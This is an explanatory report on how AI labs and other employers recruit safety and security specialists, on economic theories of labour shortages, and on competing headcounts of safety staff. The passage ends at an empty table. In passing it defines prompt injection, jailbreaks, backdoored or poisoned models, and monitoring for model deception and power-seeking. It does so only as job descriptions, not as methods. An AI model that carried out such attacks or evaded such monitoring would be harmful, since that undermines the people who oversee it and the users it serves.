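# Hiring for AI safety and security: how AI firms compete for specialists and what the shortage implies

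## Safety, security and capabilities jobs, and what a shortage is

Hiring for AI safety and security means recruiting people who keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, defend those systems against attack, and protect the companies that build them. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, recruit these specialists, as do outside evaluators, governments and a growing number of ordinary firms. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Recruiters say there are too few specialists. Critics say the labs employ far fewer people on safety than on making models more powerful. Both claims are hard to check because the labs do not publish how many people they have working on safety.

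Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The labs declined to give Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, any staff numbers, so the comparison is based on an outside estimate. The London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the safety count was too low but gave no figure of their own.

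Companies are reluctant to describe their in-house AI expertise, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) on how the US government could call in experts during an AI emergency. They are reluctant partly for security and partly because the fields in which a company concentrates its experts can reveal what it plans to sell. Practitioners interviewed for the report said that the government also has no comprehensive database of its own security-cleared AI specialists.

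The term "safety staff" is also confusing because it can cover people with almost no training in common, such as a mathematician who studies how models form goals, a hacker who attacks the company's own products, and a former intelligence officer who looks for spies.

### Four kinds of work

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI models able to do more. In the job advert *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, Anthropic seeks an engineer for the team that trains its production models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and the engineer would keep it running reliably, efficiently and at scale. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for good results, usually comes later. In *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, Anthropic credits its reinforcement learning team with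 large effects on how well two earlier models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, could write code and act on their own.

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic seeks a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* to build and run machine learning experiments that help people understand and steer powerful systems. The core skill is machine learning research, which capabilities teams also need. Anthropic lists all three of these posts under the same heading, "AI Research & Engineering". A safety team may therefore compete for recruits first with other teams at its own company.

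AI security work protects AI models and the systems around them from attack, theft and misuse. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, for example, is a job for a software security expert who has learned about AI. The engineer spends most of their time attacking the company's own agents, products such as Codex and Operator that carry out tasks for a user, and then helps other engineers fix the flaws. Some of these flaws are specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read so that it follows them instead of the user's. Others, such as tricking a program into using its legitimate permissions for someone else's purposes, existed long before language models. OpenAI looks for at least seven years of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) or similar work. It also wants experience of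 assessing AI-powered systems, but lists a background in AI or data science only as a bonus.

Company security protects an AI firm's own networks, secrets and staff, and includes counterintelligence, which means detecting and thwarting spies. OpenAI wants its *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) to have eight or more years of investigative experience in counterintelligence, insider risk, cybersecurity or a related field, and a US security clearance or the eligibility to get one. The investigator leads cases that last for months and may involve employees, outside attackers or suppliers. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* has a narrower job, investigating leaks, theft and tampering around unreleased hardware. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, a Swedish news report from December 2026, describes an Anthropic advertisement for an engineer to find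 listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters in its data centres. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters story from November, reports that OpenAI dismissed an engineer after finding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

### Where the labels overlap

Jobs don't divide as neatly as these definitions. Glass.ai's count, which Mint published, included people who align AI tools with human values, people who make the tools secure, bug bounty participants (outsiders who report flaws for a reward) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. The total therefore covers more than AI safety work, strictly defined, and probably includes people who aren't "staff". Anthropic objects that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". If so, a search for safety specialists will miss engineers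 who spend part of the week on safety, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of their time it takes.

Some jobs cover two kinds of security. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a single team that pursues both adversaries who try to break into the company's systems and people who misuse its models. Elsewhere the company separates security from safety. OpenAI (2026) already had a Security Bug Bounty when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for reports of serious abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

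The border between safety and capabilities is harder to draw than either of these, because the same technique can serve both. One job at Anthropic includes work on scaling up reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers, usually after learning from human judgements, and training then pushes the second model towards answers that score well. LawAI has some reason to class training from human feedback and reward modelling as safety engineering, since they are among the main ways to make a model behave well. But developers also use them to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for, so an engineer in this job could fairly be counted as either safety or capabilities staff.

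The labels have also changed with fashion. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) called the switch from AI "safety" to AI "security" one of the year's biggest changes of mood. LawAI's definition of "AI security talent" reflects this switch. It covers people with the technical expertise to identify, reduce and respond to AI risks that threaten national security, including accidents such as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as well as theft and sabotage. An alignment researcher who would have counted as safety staff in 2023 can count as security talent two years later while doing the same job.

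### A typology of AI security talent

LawAI sorts these people by function in an appendix. The appendix is meant to tell officials whom to call in a crisis, so it focuses on skills that help once something has gone wrong. The last column of the table below applies the definitions above and is not from LawAI.

| LawAI's category | Examples of the skills | Nearest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Alignment theory, interpretability, training from human feedback, monitoring a model's written reasoning | AI safety |
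| Security engineering | Storing model weights securely, access control, hardening data centres | AI security, company security |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing capabilities, automated attacks on models, spotting deception or power-seeking | AI safety, AI security |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Interrupting collusion, feedback spirals and attacks between AI agents | AI safety, AI security |
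| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watching deployed models in real time, rolling them back, shutting them down at chip level | AI safety, AI security |
| Adversarial machine learning defence | Preventing and removing back doors and poisoned training data | AI security |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Resisting prompt injection and jailbreaks, securing the interfaces that customers' software uses | AI security |
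| Data integrity and forensics | Detecting contaminated data, tracing where a dataset came from | AI security |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking controls against published standards, writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | AI safety |

The table has nine rows, but LawAI's summary lists eight categories. The summary omits security engineering and puts the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under adversarial defence. The omission matters for counting workers, because security engineering is the category closest to conventional cybersecurity and so has the largest pool of possible recruits. Neither list includes counterintelligence investigators.

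A single incident can call for most of the nine categories. LawAI assigns six of them to the response in a hypothetical case where a hostile state plants a back door in a model that helps run critical infrastructure. For a stolen model with strong biological design abilities, it names only two, evaluation and adversarial defence. Interviewees told LawAI that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field, such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, are exceedingly rare, so an employer that needs both can have plenty of applicants who have only one.

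### Who is hiring

Frontier labs are central to the market. According to LawAI, they collectively employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Those researchers have worked with the newest systems, which is hard to do anywhere else. Large technology and security firms such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and CrowdStrike have specialised teams that secure models at scale. Start-ups, including security and defence companies, also hire specialists. They usually pay lower salaries and offer shares to make up some of the difference.

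Many ordinary companies joined the competition for security specialists in 2026. After Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, businesses that had never seen themselves as rivals to an AI lab began looking for people who could defend them. Austin Cowan, a headhunter who finds security executives for America's largest companies, told The Indian Express in May that roles which used to come up once a year were coming up every week. Makers of chips and chip machinery, such as Nvidia and the Dutch firm ASML, recruit from the same pool of intelligence veterans as the labs.

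Other employers serve public purposes on smaller budgets. METR independently tests models for dangerous abilities. Redwood Research and FAR.AI are nonprofits that study how to control and align AI. Universities and federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND also have expertise. Governments need specialists to run the same kinds of tests and to respond to emergencies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which one of LawAI's interviewees called the leading federal group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff when LawAI wrote.

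A shortage of "AI safety and security people" covers at least three labour markets, and one of them could be tight while another is slack. A lab's alignment team competes for machine learning researchers with capabilities teams, both in its own company and at other labs. Its product security team competes with almost any large business that has software to defend. The investigators who look for spies come from intelligence and law enforcement, and a lab that requires a US clearance limits itself, as the government does, to a pool made up almost entirely of American citizens.

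### What people mean by a shortage

In the narrow sense, a shortage exists when employers cannot fill posts at the pay they offer. OpenAI's senior investigator post looks like an example. A copy of the advert dated 17 February 2026 lists a salary of $230,400 to $500,000, and Dagens PS found the post still on the company's website in December, with the same range. This suggests the post was hard to fill, though a firm may hire several people through one advert. Posts can also stay unfilled while specialists are looking for work. Recruiters told The Indian Express that they were turning clients away, partly because there were too few qualified candidates. Yet the same article describes Brian Gaudenti, a security engineer with more than a decade of experience who left a large technology company in November 2025 and struggled at first to find another job. An AI start-up hired Gaudenti the following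 April, after the engineer had built a portfolio of projects with AI coding tools. Employers were short of people with a particular mix of skills, which a long security career did not by itself provide. Evidence for a shortage in this narrow sense comes from job adverts, hiring records, employer surveys, and vacancies at evaluators and government institutes. Training programmes are also relevant because they test how quickly new people can become employable.

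Others who speak of a shortage mean that pay is rising fast. Cowan said that packages of $7 million or $8 million, which would have astonished people a few years earlier, were becoming more common for security executives. Rising pay is good evidence that employers are bidding against one another. It does not show that jobs stay empty, because a high enough offer will fill a job, often with someone who leaves a similar one. A high salary in a single advert does not show that pay is rising, which requires figures for comparable jobs at two dates. The evidence for this kind of shortage includes pay data and recruiters' reports, though recruiters have a stake in the matter because they make their living from hard searches.

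The remaining claim is that society has fewer specialists than it needs, which may be called a social shortfall. This can be true even when no vacancies are open. Suppose a lab creates ten safety posts and fills them within a week. It has no shortage in the narrow sense, but if the risks called for a hundred people, the shortfall is ninety. LawAI's warning about the US government describes a social shortfall. It judged federal expertise against seven imagined crises and concluded that the government does not have enough. Yet it did not propose hiring hundreds of permanent, full-time staff, because federal budgets could not cover competitive salaries and pay ceilings under existing hiring powers would probably rule them out.

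Evidence of a social shortfall can come from headcounts and from the shares of computing power, spending and publications that go to safety. It can also come from resignations and dissolved teams, which can show what happens to safety work when it competes with a product launch. None of this evidence can establish a shortfall alone, because that requires a standard for how many specialists would be enough, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about the standard. Researchers also use economic models to examine whether a company that bears only part of the cost of an accident has reason to hire as many safety specialists as the public would want.

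## Economic theory: why a shortage can last and why firms may hire too few

In the textbook account, a shortage ends because employers who cannot fill their posts raise pay, which draws some people into the field and persuades some employers to do without. In the 1950s this did not seem to be happening with American engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked whether there was a shortage and, if so, in what sense one could exist. Economists have since built several models of markets for scarce experts. The models do not concern AI, but AI labs, evaluators and governments also want specialists sooner than anyone can train them.

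### Pay that never catches up

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, traced the shortage of engineers to fast-growing demand. Pay rises slowly because a company has to notice that a post is staying empty, find a bigger budget and perhaps give existing staff a rise so that they don't earn less than the newcomer. Pay catches up if demand stands still in the meantime, but if demand keeps growing, the pay needed to fill every post keeps rising too, and actual pay lags behind it.

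Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out how large the shortage becomes. In a single market, it depends on how many vacancies growing demand adds each year (e), how many vacancies a given rise in pay removes (m), and how fast pay rises for each vacancy (k). The number of vacancies, X, changes at the rate e − kmX, so it stops growing when X = e/(km).

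In an example with invented numbers, demand for safety researchers rises by 100 posts a year. Each extra $1,000 of annual pay reduces the gap by two posts, partly by attracting researchers and partly by reducing how many employers want to hire. Pay rises by $250 a year for each vacancy. If the market starts in balance, there are about 79 vacancies after one year and 155 after three, and the number levels off at 100 / (0.25 × 2) = 200. At that point, pay rises by $50,000 a year, which removes 100 vacancies a year. Growing demand adds the same number, so the shortage stays at 200.

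If employers reacted twice as fast, the number of vacancies would fall from 200 to 100, but pay would still rise by $50,000 a year, because its long-run rate of increase depends only on supply and demand. If demand stopped growing, half of the 200 vacancies would disappear in about 17 months. The ceiling of 200 depends on demand growing by the same amount each year, and vacancies would keep rising if each year's increase were larger than the last.

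Most of Arrow's paper is about linked markets, where workers can move between specialties and employers can substitute one specialty for another. Higher demand for one specialty then raises pay in the others, even if demand for them has not changed. Suppose, with the same invented numbers as before, that each $1,000 rise in pay in either capabilities or safety adds one vacancy in the other field. If demand for capabilities staff grows by 100 posts a year and demand for safety staff does not grow, safety still ends up with about 133 vacancies and pay that rises by about $33,000 a year, because the better-paid capabilities field keeps drawing safety staff away. Empty safety posts and rising safety pay are therefore weak evidence that labs want more safety staff than they used to.

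### Slow training and the cobweb

In Arrow's equations, supply responds to pay immediately, but a student who chooses engineering for the pay takes years to become an engineer. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) studies how this delay affects the market. *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market*, an appendix by the National Academies, the US advisory body on science and engineering, follows the process step by step for a four-year degree.

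Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 specialists earn $200,000 each. Demand then jumps to a level at which the market would eventually settle at 1,300 specialists earning $300,000 each. Nobody new can qualify for four years, so employers bid for the same 1,000 people and pay rises to $375,000. That salary attracts too many students. Four years later there are 1,525 specialists, and employers will hire that many only if pay falls to about $244,000. Enrolment drops, some people leave the field, and after another four years 1,131 specialists earn about $342,000. These steps trace a cobweb-shaped spiral on a graph of supply and demand. The swings shrink here because employers respond to pay more strongly than students do. If students responded more strongly, the swings would grow.

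In this model no job stays vacant, because pay always rises enough to match supply and demand. The "shortage" that employers complain of is a period when specialists are expensive, and a "glut" follows a few years later.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it tracked engineering enrolment closely. Early this century, American oil companies raised starting pay after decades of little hiring. By 2015, petroleum engineering courses were producing five times as many graduates as in 2005–06 (Freeman and Salzman, 2018, *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*). Two leading departments had tried to limit the growth in student numbers, but other universities took the students. The courses were soon producing more engineers than the industry was hiring, just as the oil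 price fell.

Students sometimes look further ahead than the simple cobweb model assumes. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the American data reasonably well, and this model implies milder swings. Immigration also shortens the delay. The National Academies estimated that employers wait at most a year for a skilled foreign engineer, the time it takes to apply for a visa.

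A doctorate is a slow route into AI safety. Someone who starts one because of salaries in 2026 will finish years later, when employers may want different skills or want AI systems to do part of the work. A machine learning researcher can move from capabilities to safety much sooner. That fills a safety post but opens a capabilities post, and the employer who lost the researcher may then bid for a replacement among safety researchers.

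### An earlier test in cybersecurity

Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) applied this kind of theory to cybersecurity in *Hackers Wanted*, a report for the research institute RAND. They reviewed the economic literature and interviewed people who managed or taught security professionals. The market looked much as theory would predict after a sudden rise in demand, with pay rising fast and employers competing hard for staff. Universities had already expanded their courses. They therefore expected the difficulty largely to solve itself, and warned against drastic measures. Those would take five to ten years to produce experienced people, and by then better technology might have reduced the need for them, leaving too many narrowly trained specialists. They preferred smaller steps, such as waiving civil service rules that kept federal agencies from hiring talented people. They also suggested reducing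 the demand for security staff, according to Dark Reading's *Ending Cybersecurity Labor Shortage Will Take Time*.

Interviews can show that a market fits a theory, but they are a weak test of its forecasts. The forecast period of five to ten years ended in 2024. Two years later, new technology raised demand again when Anthropic's Mythos set off a rush for security specialists, at least at the top of the market. This does not refute the theory, since demand can surge twice. But a shortage that would otherwise end on its own within ten years may persist if demand jumps again in that time.

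One of the RAND findings has held up better. Large organisations met much of their need by recruiting and training from within, but still struggled to hire or keep top-tier people. A market can have too few exceptional people even when it has enough competent ones, and most of the posts AI labs advertise are for exceptional people.

Forecasts of a shortage have a poor record too. According to Freeman and Salzman, American business leaders and officials warned of a shortage of scientists and engineers in the 1980s on the basis of misused data. The National Science Foundation was one source of these warnings, and its head eventually apologised.

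### Who pays to train people

A lab that cannot hire specialists could train its own, but it may be reluctant to pay for training if rivals can then hire the trainees away. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, argued that this need not prevent training in competitive labour markets. He distinguished general training, which is useful at many firms, from specific training, which raises a worker's output mainly at the firm that provides it. General training raises the wage that other employers will offer, so the firm that provides it has to match that wage and gets no return. The trainees do gain, so they have reason to pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

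Becker's formula for the trainee's wage is W = MP − C, where MP is what the trainee could produce without taking time out to learn, and C is the full cost of the training. If a recruit could produce $300,000 of work this year and the training costs $100,000, including the time of senior staff, the firm would pay $200,000 this year and the full market wage afterwards. A rival could then hire the recruit without harming the firm, which would already have recovered its costs.

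An employer that pays for general training and then offers less than the market wage has trouble keeping the people it trains. Becker's example was the US military, which had little difficulty attracting people to be trained but great difficulty keeping them afterwards. Well over 90% of American airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Similarly, a government institute or nonprofit evaluator that teaches people to test AI models but cannot match a lab's pay may have plenty of applicants and still be short of experienced staff.

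Specific training gives a worker knowledge that is worth little elsewhere, as when an investigator learns the layout of one company's networks. The company therefore has reason to pay for part of that training and then to offer the investigator more than they could earn elsewhere. Alignment research is mostly general in Becker's sense, since several labs can use it.

Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, pointed out that firms often pay for general training. Large German firms bore a net cost of about DM 7,500 a year per apprentice in 1991, even on assumptions chosen to keep the estimate low. Firms pay because real labour markets are not fully competitive. Changing jobs is costly, and outside employers cannot easily judge what a worker has learned. Training therefore raises a worker's pay by less than it raises the worker's output, and the employer keeps the difference, which gives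 it some reason to train.

This brings the poaching problem back in a different form, because a future employer also keeps part of the gain from training it did not pay for. Suppose training raises a researcher's output by $200,000 over a career, with half going to the researcher in pay and half to whichever firm employs them. If the researcher is likely to spend half of that career at a rival, the first firm can expect $50,000. Together, the firm and the researcher can expect $150,000, so they will not spend $160,000 on training worth $200,000, because the other $50,000 goes to the rival.

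Economists disagree about whether training subsidies would help. Acemoglu and Pischke thought they probably would in most of the simple models, though firms might keep the money without providing good training if nobody can check its quality. Moen and Rosén's *Does Poaching Distort Training?* (2004) found that poaching need not distort training if firms and workers can coordinate, such as through long-term contracts. When they can't, the model predicts too much turnover and too little training, but subsidies still make things worse.

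### Pay traded for mission

Many people want to work on AI safety because they think it matters, so an employer may be able to hire them for less. The best-known evidence that researchers accept lower pay for work they value comes from biology. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who had several job offers at once. The main sample had 66 people with 166 offers in total. By comparing offers made to the same person, Stern could separate the effect of the job from that of the scientist's ability. Jobs that allowed the scientist to publish paid about 25% less.

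Comparing different people would not have shown this. Across the whole sample, jobs that allowed publication paid almost the same as jobs that didn't, because abler scientists tended to get both high pay and freedom to publish. Similarly, AI safety researchers who earn as much as capabilities researchers may still be giving up money they could have earned elsewhere.

The size of the discount is uncertain. More than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the estimate relies on the few that did not. The estimated discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern excluded academic jobs.

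In Stern's model, work that scientists value can also raise their pay, because publishing helps a firm learn about new discoveries early and scientists with other offers can demand a share of the benefit. Pay falls only if scientists value the work at more than the share of the firm's gain they can capture. A safety researcher whose work also makes a product easier to sell may therefore be both strongly committed and very well paid.

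A mission lowers the cost of a small team more reliably than that of a large one. Suppose 50 researchers would do safety work at a lab they trust for $400,000, while everyone else wants the $500,000 they could earn in capabilities work. A lab that needs 40 researchers can hire them all at the lower rate, but one that needs 200 has to offer most of them $500,000 and will probably end up paying the rest the same.

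The discount also depends on trust. Someone who thinks a lab is reckless may demand extra pay to work there or refuse any offer. If a lab loses its reputation for taking safety seriously, the people it most wants for safety work could become the most expensive to hire. An evaluator with the same mission and no commercial product could then recruit them for less.

### Harm that falls on other people

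A company with no trouble hiring can still employ too few safety specialists if some of the harm they prevent would fall on outsiders. Economists call such a cost an externality. For example, a researcher might cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million of expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Hiring this person would gain society $4 million. But if the company would bear only $0.5 million of the harm, it would lose $0.5 million by hiring them.

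The company will hire a researcher when sH + V is greater than W, where H is the harm the researcher prevents, s is the share of that harm the company would bear, V is any other benefit to the company, and W is the cost of employing the researcher. In the example, s is 10%, and the company would hire if s rose above 20%.

Several things can increase how much of the harm a company bears. Courts can make it pay for the damage it causes. An accident can hurt its reputation and drive away customers, investors and staff. Business customers may insist on secure products before they sign a contract, and regulators can fine companies or require particular safety work. If these together made the company bear $1.5 million of the harm in the example, it would hire the researcher out of self-interest.

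Each of these pressures is weakest against rare, very large harms. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its shareholders would lose no more from a disaster that did damage worth ten times the company's value than from one that just bankrupted it. Damage to its reputation depends on people finding out what went wrong and whose model caused it. Customers have less reason to pay to protect strangers than to protect themselves. Regulators need staff who can judge a lab's safety work, so they have to compete for the same specialists.

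Some safety work, such as training from human feedback, also improves the product, which raises V. If the researcher in the example also made the model follow instructions more reliably, and customers paid an extra $0.6 million for this, the total benefit to the company would be $1.1 million and it would hire. If the argument is right, companies would not only hire few safety staff but also favor certain kinds of work. They would hire readily for safety work that makes a model more useful, and sparingly for work on disasters that may never happen. They would also spend freely on guarding their own secrets, because they would bear much of the loss from a theft.

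Another external benefit of safety research is that rivals can use the results. As Stern notes, economists have long argued that firms produce too little knowledge when others can take it. A lab that finds a better way to detect deception in models may help every other lab and receive nothing in return. The lab may still publish the method, because a disaster at a rival could bring restrictions on the whole industry.

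But capabilities research, like safety research, creates knowledge that rivals can copy, and its users may gain far more than they pay. For these reasons alone, a lab might do too little of both. To conclude that safety's *share* is too small, one must also assume that capabilities work imposes risks on outsiders, or that labs are racing one another and so do more of it than is good for them collectively. Someone who thinks H is small can accept the economic theory and still reject that conclusion.

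### What each model predicts

| Explanation | Pay | Vacancies | Safety's share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay adjusts with a delay | Climbs for as long as demand grows | Rise to a plateau, then fall once demand stops growing | Falls if capabilities demand grows faster and draws people away |
| Training is slow (cobweb) | Jumps, then drops as trainees arrive | Few, since high pay balances the market | Lags behind demand by the length of the training, then may overshoot |
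| Employers cannot recover the cost of general training | Low for trainees, with a steep rise afterwards | Many for experienced staff, few for beginners | Stays low if neither firms nor trainees will pay to train enough people |
| Specialists accept less pay for a mission | Lower than the same person could earn elsewhere | Fewer at employers that specialists trust | Larger by headcount than by payroll |
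| Outsiders bear most of the harm | No upward pressure | None, because firms do not create the posts | Small, and tilted towards work that helps the product |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A lab may open too few safety posts because most of the harm would fall on others, and still struggle to fill them because capabilities teams are bidding for the same people. Rising pay is consistent with too many of the explanations to help much in telling them apart. Vacancies are more informative. If a lab has a small safety team, many long-unfilled posts suggest that it can't find enough people, while no open posts suggest that it isn't trying to hire. Vacancies can still mislead, because an employer that expects no suitable applicants may never advertise.

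## Headcounts: how many people work on safety

If a lab's safety team is small, its vacancies can help explain why. But team sizes are hard to know because the labs do not publish them, so outsiders have to ask for the number or count for themselves.

### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also surveyed the companies. It asked each one to list the teams that mainly do technical safety research and estimate how many full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and engineers each team had. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-time staff. Companies had to count each person once, under their main team, and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

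Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai of China gave a headcount. It reported "10+" technical staff at its Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards through prompts. OpenAI named the leaders of two teams, Safety Systems and Alignment, and listed eight smaller teams and projects without saying how many people worked on any of them. Anthropic listed four teams "and more". Meta named its teams but gave no number, and the published table has no answer to this question from Google DeepMind.

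Anthropic had given the same reply, word for word, to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). LawAI explained this kind of silence by saying that a company's mix of experts can reveal what it plans to sell. That might be a reason to withhold a breakdown by team, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a single total for safety, from which a rival would learn very little.

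### The Glass.ai count

Olson published the best-known outside count in March 2026. In it, Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000.

Glass.ai looked for alignment and security staff, as well as people who try to stop AI tools from sending users into psychosis, according to Mint. The firm also considered people with titles such as "member of technical staff", which don't show what someone works on. For them it had to rely on other information online.

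This method may count too many people, because temporary fellows move on and someone who has changed jobs may not have updated their profile. It may also count too few, because a web search is very unlikely to find a researcher with a vague title and a bare LinkedIn page. Olson acknowledged that the search probably missed some relevant staff at each lab. Neither Olson nor the labs gave a margin of error.

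Glass.ai's count of safety staff would have to be badly wrong to change the general picture. If the labs had twice as many as it found, the share would be 6.8%, and with three times as many it would be about 10%, so most employees would still be doing other work. But one employee in ten is hard to call a rounding error, so Olson's harsher description of the imbalance depends on the count being roughly right.

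OpenAI replied that it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, the only figure the column gave for a single company. Anthropic said this "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job.

This objection differs from Anthropic's point that safety is spread across all its key teams. Measuring part-time safety work would require time sheets or a staff survey. But if Glass.ai had missed full-time specialists, Anthropic could have shown it with a headcount.

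Even by the count Anthropic disputed, a larger share of its staff works on safety than at the other three labs combined. Mint put Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March, according to *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express based on Financial Times reporting. That leaves roughly 2,500 of the 11,000 for Anthropic and xAI together. Anthropic's 119 safety people would then be at least 5% of its staff, while the other three labs' 254 would be at most 3% of theirs. These totals come from different sources and may not match the ones Glass.ai used, so the gap is approximate.

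Probably few of the 254 people worked at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### A count of organisations

Stephen McAleese made a wider estimate in September 2025, covering nonprofits, universities and government bodies as well as labs. It used two lists of organisations, with estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each organisation. The technical list had 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, about 620 of them at organisations that were still active. The list for policy, governance and advocacy had 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. McAleese rounded these to 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in all. A 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

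McAleese found the organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and estimated their size from their websites. For the labs, McAleese estimated how many people it would take to produce their research agendas and published work. Many non-technical organisations work on other subjects too, so McAleese also guessed what fraction of their staff work on AI safety.

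More than half of the 70 technical entries in this list have five people or fewer, and two are individual researchers. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40. METR has 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, while xAI does not appear.

One academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many university researchers do safety work without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The critic also suggested looking at Chinese research institutes, which are thinly covered. The technical list includes one group at Peking University, with ten people. McAleese agreed that the figure was a proxy for the size of the field. The count also leaves out researchers who divide their time, such as someone who spends half the week on new alignment methods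 and half testing models on ordinary benchmarks.

Some entries are too high. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a staff member said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI and the rest was broader ethics and humanities research. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The critic from academia expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. That seems likely, since one missing university department could offset several of these errors.

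The number of researchers who describe themselves on Google Scholar as working on AI governance has also grown. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from people who were already doing the work and later added the label to their profiles.

### Why Anthropic has 119 safety staff in one count and 40 in the other

The two counts differ mostly because McAleese and Glass.ai set out to count different people. McAleese looked for teams working full time to advance technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also looked for people who secure products, protect users' mental health or hold a temporary fellowship. An engineer who builds filters to block dangerous requests could easily appear in Glass.ai's count but not in McAleese's.

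The counts also used different evidence. Glass.ai searched for individuals, while McAleese estimated headcounts from research output, which misses people whose work stays inside the company. Someone who tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities may publish nothing under their own name. When a reader was surprised by such low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese replied that the figures could be underestimates because both companies had been growing rapidly.

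Timing explains some of the rest, because the counts were six months apart and Anthropic was hiring quickly. But growth alone would account for the gap only if Anthropic's safety staff had tripled in those six months.

The difference is even larger at the other labs. McAleese's list gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 45 technical safety FTEs between them, while Glass.ai found 254 people at those two labs and xAI. The choice of source therefore changes what share of specialists seem to work at the labs. On McAleese's figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employed about one in seven of the world's technical safety specialists. If Glass.ai's 373 replaced the entries for those labs, the share would be about two in five. This second estimate mixes two definitions, but the gap shows how little is known about how far a few companies dominate the market.

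The two figures for Anthropic could both be right. Forty is plausible for people doing published alignment and interpretability research in 2025, and 119 is plausible for a wider group in 2026. Because the two sources may count different groups, their figures don't show that safety staffing has tripled.

### Safety staff and total staff

McAleese fitted a curve to the number of technical safety staff from 2010 to 2025 and found that it had grown by 21% a year. At that rate, the number doubles about every three and a half years.

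The true growth rate may be higher. The list gives only each organisation's estimated size in 2025. If the curve uses that figure for every year since the organisation was founded, as seems likely from the list, it includes staff who had not yet been hired and understates past growth. The entries for organisations founded by 2022 add up to about 400 technical FTEs, but McAleese's estimate at the time was only 300. Part of that gap could also come from organisations that the first survey missed. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years would be 26% a year.

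A reader raised the opposite doubt, that growth seemed to be levelling off in 2025. McAleese answered that the data stopped in September and so left out organisations founded later in the year. A rate of 20% to 25% is a reasonable summary of growth across the whole field, but not of growth in any one lab's safety team.

The labs have grown much faster. Anthropic described itself as a team of around 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported further growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023. The latest figure for Anthropic comes from the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in 2026, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

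| Company | Date | Total staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
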